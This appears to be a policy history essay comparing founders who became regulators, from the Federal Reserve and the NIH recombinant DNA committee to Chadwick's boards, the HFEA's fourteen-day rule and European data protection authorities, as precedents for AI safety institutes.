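The Act of 1913 wrote the doctrine into law by letting the regional Reserve Banks lend to commercial banks mainly against paper of this kind. But the Reserve Banks could get around the doctrine by buying government bonds on the open market, which puts money into the economy without a commercial loan. From 1916 they could also make short loans to banks against government bonds. Officials therefore had the means to start fighting a slump if they had wanted to.

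### The dispute over 1929–33

About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and the money stock fell by roughly a third from its 1929 level. For most of that time the Federal Reserve did little. Businesses were borrowing less, so banks brought less commercial paper to the Reserve Banks. Following the doctrine, many officials took this as evidence that businesses had all the credit they needed. Under pressure from Congress, the system bought about $1 billion of government bonds in the spring and summer of 1932, then stopped.

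Economists disagree about how much of this to blame on the real bills doctrine. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in their 1963 history of American money, emphasised a loss of leadership. Benjamin Strong, the head of the New York Reserve Bank, had bought bonds to counter the milder downturns of the 1920s, and they thought he would have done so again had he not died in 1928. Allan Meltzer, in a later history of the Federal Reserve, put much more weight on the doctrine. In his view most officials, including Strong, judged policy by interest rates and how much banks were borrowing, and both measures looked reassuring in 1930. Barry Eichengreen has stressed the gold standard, which made officials afraid that easier money would drain the country's gold. The Federal Reserve acted on that fear in October 1931, when it raised interest rates during a banking crisis because gold was leaving the country.

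Mississippi provides unusually good evidence of how much officials' beliefs mattered. The state was split between two Reserve Bank districts, so its banks operated under the same federal and state laws but dealt with different officials. Officials at the Atlanta Reserve Bank believed in lending to troubled banks, while those in St. Louis believed that credit should shrink in a recession. Gary Richardson and William Troost compared the two halves of the state in a 2009 study. When panic struck in late 1930, Atlanta lent quickly and St. Louis did not, and banks in Atlanta's district survived at higher rates. Since the laws were the same in both districts, the officials' beliefs must account for much of the difference. The comparison does not settle why the system as a whole bought so few bonds, and Friedman and Schwartz could fairly argue that a stronger leader would have overruled St. Louis.

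Willis and Warburg had left long before the crash, so their own decisions cannot explain the failures. Their influence was less direct. Financial History (2016) calls real bills and the gold standard the two pillars of the original system, and supporters in 1913 thought both essential to its legitimacy. Glass had to defend the new currency in Congress against the charge that it was "fiat money" with nothing behind it. The real bills doctrine gave him an answer, and officials who abandoned it later would have seemed to concede that the charge was right. But the founders had not invented the doctrine. *The Art of Invisible Governance in Progressive Banking Reform* notes that economists who study the system's origins stress how widely people accepted it at the time, so a Board with no link to the founders might well have believed it too.

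Changing the law was not enough to change policy. In February 1932 Congress loosened the rules on what the Reserve Banks could lend against and what could back their notes, but the bond purchases still ended within months. The Banking Act of 1935 made the wider lending powers permanent and reorganised the Board. Adolph Miller, an economist who joined in 1914 and remained one of the doctrine's firmest defenders, left when the new Board took over in 1936.

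### From Asilomar to the guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some feared that *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, might become dangerous if it carried genes from a tumour virus. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, to set up an advisory committee. NIH did so that October.

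About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to let most experiments resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The committee first met the day after the conference closed, and in June 1976 NIH issued guidelines stricter than the Asilomar proposals.

The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ranged from P1, an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest viruses. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. To put random pieces of monkey DNA into *E. coli*, for example, a scientist needed either a P4 laboratory or a P3 laboratory with the most thoroughly tested weakened bacteria. NIH prohibited a few kinds of experiment, including any release of the new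 organisms into the environment.

Some of the people who argued for rules later applied them. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had called for a broader pause than Berg's group wanted. He went to Asilomar, joined the NIH committee and led the work on a weakened strain of *E. coli*. That work changed his mind, and in April 1977 he wrote to the director of NIH that even the usual, unweakened laboratory strain could hardly survive in the gut and that he no longer thought it a serious hazard.

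Specialists in infectious disease also concluded, at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, that the laboratory strain could not become an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists then tested the original fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, though some of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when the scientists injected it.

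NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and again several times in the early 1980s. By 1980 most work with the standard laboratory strain needed only a P1 laboratory and a notice to a local safety committee.

### Why revision was easy

NIH's rules were much easier to change because they were guidelines, not regulations. The penalty for breaking them was the loss of research money. To change them, the director published a proposal, took comments and heard from the committee. He did not have to meet, for each organism, the standard of proof that the court later required of OSHA for each chemical. Several bills in Congress in 1977 and 1978 would have given the controls a statutory basis, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed.

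The committee's doctrine was also easier to test than the Federal Reserve's real-bills doctrine. A laboratory can check within months whether modified bacteria can infect a mouse. But the real-bills doctrine predicted low borrowing, which the slump also produced, so the worst years of the Depression seemed to confirm it.

The guidelines are a less encouraging precedent than they first appear, because the direction of change also mattered. OSHA wanted to tighten its limits, at a cost to companies that could afford lawyers, whereas NIH wanted to loosen its rules, which benefited scientists who were well organised and represented on the committee. Anyone harmed by a mistake would have had no part in the debate, like the pedestrians whom the first car standards neglected. The committee could also add controls, and by 1985 it had drawn up guidance for the first human gene therapy trials, but few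 researchers in that new field yet had established work to lose.

### Public members and their critics

Nearly all of the committee's first members were scientists. A political scientist and an ethicist joined in the early years, but the main change came in 1978, when Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, had to approve the first loosening of the guidelines. He expanded the committee to 25 members and reserved about a third of the seats for people who knew about subjects like law, ethics, public health or the environment. The new guidelines also required each university's safety committee to take at least a fifth of its members from outside the university.

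The larger committee did not approve everything scientists proposed. In 1981 two of its members, the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. After a year of debate the committee simplified them but kept them compulsory for institutions that took NIH money.

Critics had objected to the arrangement from the beginning. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff compared them to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. NIH was also paying for the research it oversaw, a milder form of the conflict of interest that had discredited the Atomic Energy Commission. The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no NIH money, although many agreed to follow them.

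Sheldon Krimsky, a science policy scholar who served on the enlarged committee, argued that the organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, which made the problem one of laboratory safety that biologists were the obvious people to solve. The historian Susan Wright thought the evidence for loosening the rules was also narrow, because participants at the Falmouth meeting had concentrated on epidemics and said less about risks to laboratory workers. No one has traced a disease outbreak to the experiments that NIH released from control, which supports the scientists' judgement about epidemics, the risk they chose to focus on.

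NIH's rules were harder to defend outside the laboratory. The 1978 revision had allowed exceptions to the ban on releasing modified organisms, and in 1983 NIH approved a plan by University of California scientists to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, sued under the same environmental law that the Atomic Energy Commission had failed to follow. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the experiment, because NIH had not properly considered whether the bacteria would spread.

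## Does the public accept founders as regulators?

The American committee on recombinant DNA began as a body of scientists and did not give public members a substantial role until 1978. In Britain, Edwin Chadwick helped write the laws on poor relief and public health, worked for the bodies that applied them, and lost both posts when Parliament turned against those bodies. By contrast, the biologist Anne McLaren supplied much of the scientific case for a limit on embryo research and later sat on the authority that enforces it, which has operated since 1991. The usual explanation for the different outcomes is that lay people control the embryo authority and anyone can understand its best-known limit, though the two British cases also differ in subject, century, personalities and whose money was at stake.

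### Chadwick and the new poor law

In the early 1830s, parishes in England and Wales taxed property to support people who could not support themselves. The government set up a royal commission on this system in 1832. Chadwick, a young barrister, had been working for Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who judged laws by the happiness they produced and wanted central inspectors to enforce them. Chadwick joined the commission as an assistant, became a full member in 1833, and wrote most of its 1834 report with the economist Nassau Senior.

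The members of the 1832 Royal Commission on the Poor Laws argued that parishes which topped up low wages were encouraging idleness and pushing wages down further. They proposed offering able-bodied applicants help only inside a workhouse, and making life there less attractive than that of the poorest independent labourer. They expected that only people in real need would accept, so officials would not have to investigate anyone's circumstances. In the 1960s the economist Mark Blaug re-examined the questionnaires that parishes had returned to the commission and found that they did not support its main charge against wage supplements.

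The Poor Law Amendment Act of August 1834 followed most of the report. It grouped parishes into unions under elected guardians and gave three commissioners in London power to make rules on workhouse diet, labour and discipline. Chadwick had hoped to be a commissioner, but ministers made him the secretary, and he quarrelled with his superiors for years.

The new commission had little input legitimacy. Property owners and ratepayers elected the guardians. The richest voters had several votes each, and the people most likely to need relief usually had none. The commissioners could not sit in the House of Commons, a rule meant to keep poor relief out of party politics. Opponents called them the "bashaws of Somerset House", after Turkish governors and the building where the commissioners worked.

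Opinion of the commission's results depended on who was paying for relief. Spending fell from about £6.3 million in 1834 to about £4 million in 1837, which pleased ratepayers. Then the commission moved into the industrial north during a slump. Workhouses were meant to push people to look for work, but a weaver whose mill had closed for two months already had reason to look. Crowds attacked guardians' meetings, and Todmorden, on the border of Lancashire and Yorkshire, resisted building a workhouse until the 1870s.

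### The bones at Andover

Inmates of the workhouse at Andover, in Hampshire, crushed bones for fertiliser. In August 1845 the public learned that they were so hungry that they ate the gristle and marrow, some of it putrid. The local guardians had set rations below the commission's minimum, and the master was diverting part of what remained. Most of the fault was local, but the scandal did more damage to the commission than to the local officials.

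Thomas Wakley, a radical MP and the founder of *The Lancet*, raised the case in the Commons. The Home Secretary could promise an inquiry, but he did not run the commission and had little to gain by defending it. The commissioners could not answer for themselves there. They gave the inquiry to Henry Parker, the assistant commissioner responsible for the district, so he was examining his own supervision. They later made him resign, and he took his grievance to the public. MPs set up a select committee in 1846, and Chadwick used it to testify that the commissioners had neglected to hold proper board meetings.

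Walter Bagehot, the Victorian writer on the constitution, used the poor law as his main example of why an agency needs a protector in the Commons. He wrote that when an independent body had no such protector, "Parliament always poked at it, till it made it impossible." The Poor Law Commission's powers were due to expire in 1847, and ministers replaced it with a Poor Law Board whose president could sit in Parliament, but gave Chadwick no place on the new board.

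The new board ran the same workhouses under much the same law. In 1848 a report on the workhouse at Huddersfield described overcrowding and disease that some people thought worse than anything at Andover, yet the board lasted until 1871. Having a minister who could answer questions probably helped it survive, but the quarrels inside the old commission ended at the same time, and that may have helped too.

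### How Bentham's followers got into office

The political scientist S. E. Finer, who wrote Chadwick's biography, later described how such a small circle gained so much influence. In a 1972 essay he distinguished three processes:

1. *Irradiation*: Bentham's followers drew a wider set of politicians, writers and officials into their salons, committees and societies, and passed on some of their enthusiasm.
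2. *Suscitation*: they arranged public inquiries, chose and coached witnesses, and publicised the findings to create a demand for action.
3. *Permeation*: they took official posts, then used those posts to recruit more allies and start new inquiries.

Chadwick's poor law career and public health campaign both fit this sequence closely. But suscitation can make it look as if the people a law will affect have consented when they haven't. The witnesses and petitioners belonged to the campaign, which the weavers of Todmorden had not joined.

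Oliver MacDonagh had already argued in 1958 that intolerable conditions and the pressures of administration drove the growth of government far more than doctrine did. He had studied the laws that protected emigrants at sea. Parliament passed one in 1803, later found that hardly anyone was enforcing it, and in the 1830s began to appoint officers at the ports. The officers discovered loopholes and asked for stronger laws and central supervision. With experience they came to treat regulation as continuous work, and they did not need to have read Bentham to do so.

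Finer is more convincing on the poor law, because Chadwick and Senior had a complete design before any inspector left London. MacDonagh's account better fits public health after Chadwick left, when doctors and local officials kept extending the law as they found gaps in it. Their requests came from daily experience, so opponents found it harder to dismiss them as a philosopher's system.

### "Bullied into health"

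Chadwick's superiors at the Poor Law Commission had excluded him from most of its business, so he began investigating disease. His 1842 report on the sanitary condition of the labouring population appeared under his own name because the commissioners would not sign it. It put the average age at death in labouring families at 17 in Manchester and 38 in rural Rutland. The actuary F. G. P. Neison pointed out that this measure was misleading because a fast-growing town has many children and therefore many deaths at young ages. The gap was still real, and Chadwick's remedy of piped water, drains and paid local officials was mostly sound.

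Edwin Chadwick wrongly believed that the smell of rotting matter caused fevers, so he wanted filth out of houses as fast as possible. As a member of London's sewers commission, he had the sewers flushed into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank. Cholera killed about 14,000 people in the capital in 1848–49, and the flushing probably made the epidemic worse.

The Public Health Act of August 1848 created a General Board of Health. Chadwick was its full-time member, and Thomas Southwood Smith, a physician who had been Bentham's friend, soon joined him. The board could impose a local health authority on any district where more than 23 in every 1,000 people died each year. Elsewhere, it could do so only if a tenth of the ratepayers asked.

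Well over a hundred places came under the Act within a few years, but the board quickly made enemies. It wanted to take over London's water companies and private cemeteries. Chadwick insisted on narrow glazed pipes for drainage and treated engineers who preferred large brick sewers as incompetent. Local politicians resented taking orders from London, and ratepayers objected to the cost.

Unlike the Poor Law Commission, the General Board had a minister as its president, but he also ran another department. One president, Lord Seymour, disliked the board while he chaired it and led the attack on it after he left office. In July 1854 the Commons narrowly refused to renew its powers. *The Times* wrote that it would rather take its chance with cholera than be "bullied into health". Chadwick, at 54, retired on a pension and never held a government post again.

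Parliament immediately set up a new board under Sir Benjamin Hall, an MP, which lasted until 1858. Many of Chadwick's reforms lasted much longer. The local boards of health grew into the sanitary authorities that the Public Health Act of 1875 made responsible for water and sewers throughout England and Wales. Today's workplace safety inspectorate developed from the factory inspectors he helped propose in 1833. His less admired reforms, the poor law unions and their workhouses, survived until 1930.

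### A philosopher in the chair

Britain had no law on creating human embryos outside the body when Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. In July 1982 the government appointed an inquiry under the Oxford philosopher Mary Warnock, with members from a wide range of professions, as the Social Services Secretary told MPs (Hansard, 1984). McLaren was its leading scientist. The committee had to decide whether to allow experiments on human embryos and, if so, for how long after fertilisation.

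The Warnock committee met on 9 November 1983 to decide whether to allow research on human embryos. Franklin (2020), in *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years*, reports that, according to the meeting's first paper, opponents of IVF, embryo research and surrogacy outnumbered supporters fifty to one among the people who had written in. By the end of the day, the members had largely agreed to allow research, but only until the fourteenth day after fertilisation.

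An American government ethics board had already proposed the fourteen-day limit in 1979, when, according to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, it seemed more than enough for any research then possible. The biological argument for the limit rests on landmarks that McLaren set out for the committee. On about the fifteenth day, a line of cells called the *primitive streak* appears, and the embryo begins to sort itself into the layers that will form the body. Until roughly then, it can still split into identical twins, so it is hard to call it one particular individual.

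Warnock chose to write the rule as a number of days rather than as a developmental landmark. In an interview quoted by Franklin, she explained that another scientist could always propose a more important landmark or say that a particular embryo was developing late, but nobody could dispute a count of days. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14". The eventual law departed slightly from her advice by setting the limit at fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first.

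The process was less open than its reputation suggests. The committee received 695 letters and submissions from the public and evidence from about 300 specialists and organisations. But *A 14-day limit for bioethics* notes that it never published this evidence or explained how the evidence had shaped its recommendations. Some of the committee's own members also disagreed with the recommendations. Three of the sixteen opposed any research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research.

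### From a hostile vote to a lay authority

A clear limit did not by itself win Parliament's trust. In February 1985, seven months after Warnock's report set out her limit, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research altogether. The bill failed only because opponents used up the time available for debate.

The Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' college then set up a voluntary licensing body with a lay chair, which inspected clinics and applied the 14-day limit before any law required it. Researchers, patients and sympathetic MPs formed a campaign group called Progress, which stressed what research might do for families with inherited diseases. In April 1990 a team under Robert Winston reported the first pregnancies from embryos it had tested for such diseases. A few days later MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research.

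The limit was therefore only one of several causes of the change of mind, but it let MPs support research without supporting everything scientists might want later. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin calls the result a pragmatic social contract, under which scientists may do controversial work if they accept very strict oversight backed by criminal law. She based her account on committee files found in 2016.

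The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license clinics and research. Its chair and deputy chair may not be doctors or people who have worked with embryos or funded research on them. People from those groups must hold at least a third of the other seats but fewer than half. Ministers appoint members for up to three years at a time, and members with an interest in a licence may not take part in the decision. McLaren joined the authority, but under these rules she could not lead it, and she and her fellow professionals could not outvote the other members.

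Ruth Deech, a lawyer who chaired the HFEA from 1994 to 2002, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that her school had not even taught her the "facts of life". She thought this did not matter, because her task was to explain the science and the ethical problems to the public in ordinary language (Hansard, 2026). Her colleagues at the HFEA included a bishop, a rabbi and an actress.

### The authority's record

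The HFEA can point to good results. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for peers, reports incidents in fewer than 1 per cent of more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation in 2024–25. About one in 32 British births now follows IVF. The birth rate per fresh embryo transferred rose from 8 per cent in 1991 to 31 per cent in 2023, though better medicine must account for most of that. Regulation is a more plausible cause of the fall in multiple births, which are riskier for mothers and babies. Geeta Nargund, a member of the HFEA's board, told the Lords that they had dropped from 30 per cent of IVF births in the 1990s to 3 per cent.

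In 2010 the government proposed to close the authority and give its work to other regulators. Most respondents to a consultation objected, and ministers abandoned the plan in January 2013.

The HFEA's most prominent critic is Winston, now a Labour peer. In the 2026 debate he said it had started as a great organisation but was no longer fit for purpose. He said inspectors had praised his laboratory one year and condemned it the next, although nothing they had praised had changed. He blamed jealous examiners from private practice, and said the episode had driven one of the country's best embryologists out of embryo research. This is one side of an old quarrel, but it shows that a lay board does not remove every conflict of interest, because it still relies on professionals to inspect other professionals.

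The HFEA also says that its powers are out of date. Patients now pay privately for 73 per cent of treatment, and some firms sell fertility services online without needing a licence. One of them, Apricity, closed at the start of 2025 while patients were in the middle of treatment, and the HFEA had no authority to step in. It also cannot fine a clinic, but it can suspend or remove the clinic's licence, which harms the patients it is trying to protect.

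### Fourteen days or thirty

For decades the 14-day rule barely restricted research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for that long. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* describes how two teams, one American and one British, came close enough to the limit in 2016 that they had to stop. Scientists soon began asking for a longer limit, hoping to study the stages at which many miscarriages and congenital conditions begin.

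In November 2024 the HFEA recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to keep embryos for up to 28 days. Parliament would also have to change or remove the law's reference to the primitive streak (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Thompson acknowledged in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* that some people who accept research up to 14 days opposed the change because they thought scientists should first learn more from that period.

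Estimates of public opinion depend on how it is measured. Right To Life UK, which campaigns against embryo research, accused the HFEA of ignoring "overwhelming opposition" in the responses to its own consultation on changing the law. Progress Educational Trust, which descends from the 1980s campaign, cites two opinion surveys and a public dialogue between 2017 and 2023 that found people open to an extension. The surveys are a better guide to the general public's views, because people with strong objections are more likely to answer a consultation, as the letters sent to Warnock showed in 1983.

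On 8 December 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, recommended a legal maximum of 30 days. Each project that went beyond 14 days would have to justify its own limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence condition. The council had held a long public dialogue, including a citizens' summit of more than 100 people broadly representative of the population, according to its earlier briefing (Nuffield Council on Bioethics). The recommendation would give participants the clear legal limit they wanted, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether a project had kept to its own limit of, say, 22 days than to check a single rule for everyone.

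Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, objected that the public had heard about the benefits from the scientists who stood to gain. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she wondered whether the fourteen-day rule had ever been a moral constraint, since it forbade only what was not yet possible and became negotiable once that changed. The Bishop of Chelmsford, who had her own children after IVF treatment, defended the existing limit on moral grounds in the June debate. The government told peers in that debate that it had no time to amend the Act in the current session, so the fourteen-day limit remains law.

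### Was it lay control?

Comparing Chadwick only with the HFEA changes too many things at once. Other bodies from his own time allow a fairer test.

| Body | Founder's position | Who answered for it in Parliament | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspectorate (1833) | Chadwick helped propose it but held no post | The Home Secretary | It survived |
| Poor Law Commission (1834) | Chadwick was secretary | No minister of its own | Parliament replaced it in 1847 |
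| Poor Law Board (1847) | Chadwick held no post | Its own president | It lasted until 1871, when a larger department took over |
| General Board of Health (1848) | Chadwick was the full-time member | A minister with another department to run | Parliament removed Chadwick in 1854 |
| HFEA (1991) | McLaren sat with a minority of professionals | The Health Secretary | It still operates |

Victorian dislike of central government cannot explain the whole difference, because the factory inspectors and the Poor Law Board survived it. Chadwick's temperament explains more, especially in 1854, when Parliament removed him but kept a Board of Health for four more years. It explains less about the northern riots of the 1830s, because the crowds hated the workhouse itself and would have done so under a more tactful secretary.

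Public acceptance also depends on what is being regulated. Fertility clinics offer people a child they badly want, whereas workhouses were deliberately unpleasant. But embryo research caused bitter conflict in other rich countries. Franklin cites the political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, who found that the HFEA approved one contentious technique after another without the uproar or deadlock that similar debates produced in Germany and the United States. They suggest extensive public consultation was the reason. This is evidence that the British process helped, although the three countries also differ in religion, history and abortion politics.

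The interests at stake are the rival explanation that is hardest to rule out. Chadwick threatened the income of water companies, cemetery owners and engineers, who would all have been better off without his board. The embryologists of 1990, by contrast, had good reason to fear a ban after the vote for Powell's bill, so they asked for a regulator and helped to make it work. The HFEA's main opponents objected on moral grounds and had no business to lose.

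The lay majority still protected the authority from the charge that had followed Chadwick throughout his career, that the inventor of a system was judging its results. No one could say this of Deech, and an opponent who wanted to remove the authority's founders would have found only one scientist among its many members. McLaren gave up control of the institution, and the rule she helped create has lasted more than 35 years.

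## What happened when privacy experts wrote and enforced data protection law?

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use and pass on information about identifiable people. It is the closest digital precedent for the AI safety institutes, because its founders often became regulators and the technology they regulated kept changing. Spiros Simitis, a law professor in Frankfurt, worked on the world's first data protection act and then enforced it for sixteen years. He faced no bar like the British law that prevented Anne McLaren from leading the authority whose main rule she had helped create.

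### The professor who became commissioner

The German state of Hesse passed its data protection act on 7 October 1970, while it was moving government records onto shared computers. The drafters worried mainly about the government, and the act covered only public bodies. It also required the new commissioner to watch whether computers were shifting power from parliament to the executive. Parliament therefore elects the commissioner. According to the City of Wiesbaden, only the state's constitutional court can remove him or her.

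The Bremen data protection authority (2023) wrote in its obituary of Simitis that he helped prepare the act, while Hesse's parliament and government called him its author in a death notice (Hessischer Landtag und Hessische Landesregierung, 2023). The first account is safer, since death notices tend to give generous credit.

Willi Birkelbach, a Social Democratic politician, was commissioner until 1975. Simitis then held the post until 1991 while keeping his university chair, and he stayed on after the Christian Democrats won the state in 1987. By contrast, Florence Kelley, whom a governor could dismiss, lost her post less than a year after her patron's defeat.

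Peter Hustinx followed a similar path in the Netherlands. He worked on Dutch and international data protection rules as a lawyer in the Justice Ministry, and in 1991 he became head of the Dutch authority. He also chaired the Article 29 Working Party, the joint committee of the European Union's national authorities, whose members re-elected him in March 1998. From 2004 to 2014 he was the first European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.

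### Fiat's managers and the 1995 Directive

In the 1980s the European Commission, several powerful governments and much of industry resisted a common European privacy law. Newman (2008), in *Building Transnational Civil Liberties*, asks why they got one anyway, and credits the national authorities, which had expertise, legal powers and contacts with one another. His argument runs roughly as follows:

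1. The national laws of the 1970s gave some authorities power over the export of personal data.
2. Other members of the European Community had no such laws, so data sent there lost its protection. In 1989 Belgium, Greece, Italy and Portugal had no general act.
3. Authorities blocked transfers to these countries, or threatened to.
4. They jointly demanded a binding European law.
5. The Commission wanted a single market by the end of 1992, and blocked data would obstruct it. It proposed a directive in September 1990.

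France passed its data protection law in 1978, after *Le Monde* revealed a plan to link government files through a single number for each citizen. The law created a commission, CNIL. On 26 June 1989 Fiat's French subsidiary registered a file on its senior managers that it planned to send to headquarters in Turin. CNIL's *10e rapport d'activité 1989* (1990) describes the contents, such as names and career histories, as not particularly sensitive. Private companies normally only had to declare such files and collect a receipt.

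But Italy had no data protection act and had not ratified the Council of Europe's 1981 convention on the subject. On 11 July CNIL withheld the receipt. It said the transfer would need prior authorisation unless Fiat in Turin promised by contract to follow the convention and the French act. Fiat supplied the contract and CNIL issued the receipt at once. The managers could go to court if the company broke the contract, although they had not signed it.

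That September a French cancer institute wanted to share patient data with a research centre in Brussels. CNIL agreed on condition that French doctors replaced patients' names with codes and obtained written consent. It also used the case to put diplomatic pressure on Belgium, by asking the French government to raise the country's lack of a data protection law with the Belgian government.

By then, the data protection authorities were coordinating. In March 1989, the authorities of France, West Germany and the Benelux countries discussed the Schengen agreement, under which their governments planned to drop border checks and share a police database. They declared that the database should not start operating until each country had an independent supervisor. At a conference in Berlin that August, the commissioners from European Community countries called for the convention's principles to bind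 every member state and the Community's institutions. Belgium passed its first general data protection act in 1992.

According to Fogarty (2009), in *Review of Protectors of Privacy*, Newman's book attributes the regulators' campaign both to a belief in privacy and to a wish to protect their regulatory authority. Fogarty thought the book left unclear how strong the belief was. The Fiat case fits either motive, since CNIL would have had little authority if companies could avoid it by sending their files to Turin.

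### Evidence from the Council's minutes

For *Transgovernmental Networks vs. Democracy*, Bignami (2005) obtained the records of the governments' negotiations and judged the authorities less powerful. She found only three blocked transfers in the literature, Fiat's and two from Sweden to Britain, all to countries that had no privacy law at the time. The negotiators showed little concern that differences between national laws would stop data from crossing borders, and some doubted that the directive was a trade measure.

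They also removed most of the powers that the Commission had proposed to exercise at European level. Under the first draft, a country that wanted to allow a data transfer to a non-member with weak protection had to notify the other members and wait ten days to let them object. The final text required the country to notify them only after it had authorised the transfer. Britain, Ireland, Denmark and the Netherlands thought the whole plan bureaucratic. France, which had strict rules, did not want the Commission to write new ones. Bignami concludes that governments would not hand decisions to a network while they disagreed about how much privacy mattered.

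The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Bignami mainly explains why the authorities' network got so little power, and Newman why there was a directive. A threat to block transfers can work even if it is rarely carried out, and the cancer case shows that CNIL imposed conditions on transfers more often than the list of outright refusals suggests. Still, if governments had been acting out of fear that their data would be blocked, their minutes should show more of it. The European Union's directive says that uneven protection may prevent transfers between members, but this is weak evidence because the drafters had to present the law as a single-market measure to use the voting rules they had chosen.

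The EU adopted the directive in October 1995, with Britain abstaining. It required every member state to have a data protection authority and gave the authorities a formal joint committee. In exchange, the authorities lost their strongest leverage, because the directive barred member states from blocking data transfers to one another on privacy grounds. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, traces two later defeats to this loss. The authorities could not stop a 2000 agreement on sending data to American companies, or a 2006 law that made telecoms firms store records of their customers' communications. The EU's Court of Justice eventually struck down both.

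### What "complete independence" means

The directive required the authorities to act with "complete independence". In most German states, the authorities that supervised private companies answered to the state government. Germany argued that the directive required independence only from those companies, and that democracy required ministers to be able to correct officials.

The Commission sued, with Hustinx's office supporting it in court. In March 2010 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany. It held that an authority must be free from any direct or indirect outside influence. The risk of political interference was enough to breach the rule, because officials might adjust their decisions in advance to please a minister. Parliament could still appoint an authority's leaders, define its powers and require reports, and the courts could review its decisions. In 2011 Hesse gave its commissioner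 responsibility for private companies as well as public bodies, forty years after the office opened.

Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority in 2012, more than two years before the commissioner's term was due to end. The Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that ending his term early was illegal, but he did not get his job back.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, set more detailed rules for data protection authorities. Members of an authority serve at least four years, and a government may dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the job. Each authority chooses its own staff and must have adequate resources. These protections do little to limit whom a government appoints. In 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as one of its three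 data protection commissioners, although the Irish authority is Meta's main privacy regulator in Europe. Critics objected, but her past employment does not prove that she will favour the company.

### Large fines and thin staffing

The founders' network could not have passed the GDPR on its own. By early 2013 companies had hired former members of parliament and officials to lobby against it, and Rossi argues that the European Parliament was moving toward the companies' position. In June Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed mass surveillance of internet users. Rossi counted articles in leading newspapers in five countries and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled. In March 2014 the Parliament voted for a strong version of the law. The timing supports his argument, though a newspaper count cannot show why individual members changed their minds.

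The GDPR let authorities fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It also gave the lead in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its main European office. For Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok that country is Ireland. The authorities' joint board can overrule the lead authority, a power that governments had refused the network in 1995. In 2023 the board made the Irish authority fine Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. In its draft decision, the Irish authority had ordered Meta to stop the transfers but proposed no fine.

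Such cases are rare. The campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, calculated from official figures that about 1.3 per cent of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Enforcement is less weak than this suggests, because many complaints are minor or end in a correction. In 2024 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights published interviews with staff from all 27 national authorities, and many said that handling complaints left them too few people for investigations of their own. Governments have not funded the authorities adequately, although the law requires it. The EU adopted deadlines for cross-border cases in late 2025, but they do not apply until 2027.

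Bignami had worried about another weakness, that nobody in particular is accountable for what a network fails to do. A citizen can challenge a formal decision in court, but has much less recourse when regulators in several countries settle a matter informally or let it drop. Each national parliament can question only its own country's data protection authority.

### Reform in 2026

Many of the GDPR's principles come from the laws of the 1970s and the 1981 convention. Under these principles, an organisation should collect data for a stated purpose, keep no more than it needs and let people see and correct their records. They suited a government computer centre with a list of files, but are harder to apply to an AI developer that gathers billions of web pages before it knows what people will use the model for.

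The rules also have drawbacks. The economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new ones. They could not easily measure what users gained in privacy, so their study doesn't establish whether the benefits outweighed the losses.

Authorities have applied the principles flexibly without new legislation. Italy's regulator made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023, then let it return with more information for users and a way for them to object to the use of their data. In December 2024 the joint board said that developers could sometimes train models on personal data without consent, if their interest in doing so outweighed the effect on the people whose data they used.

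The Commission went further in November 2025 with a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission said the package would save €5 billion by 2029. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information might fall outside the law for a company that could not identify the person it described, even if someone else could. Another would have made it easier to justify AI training.

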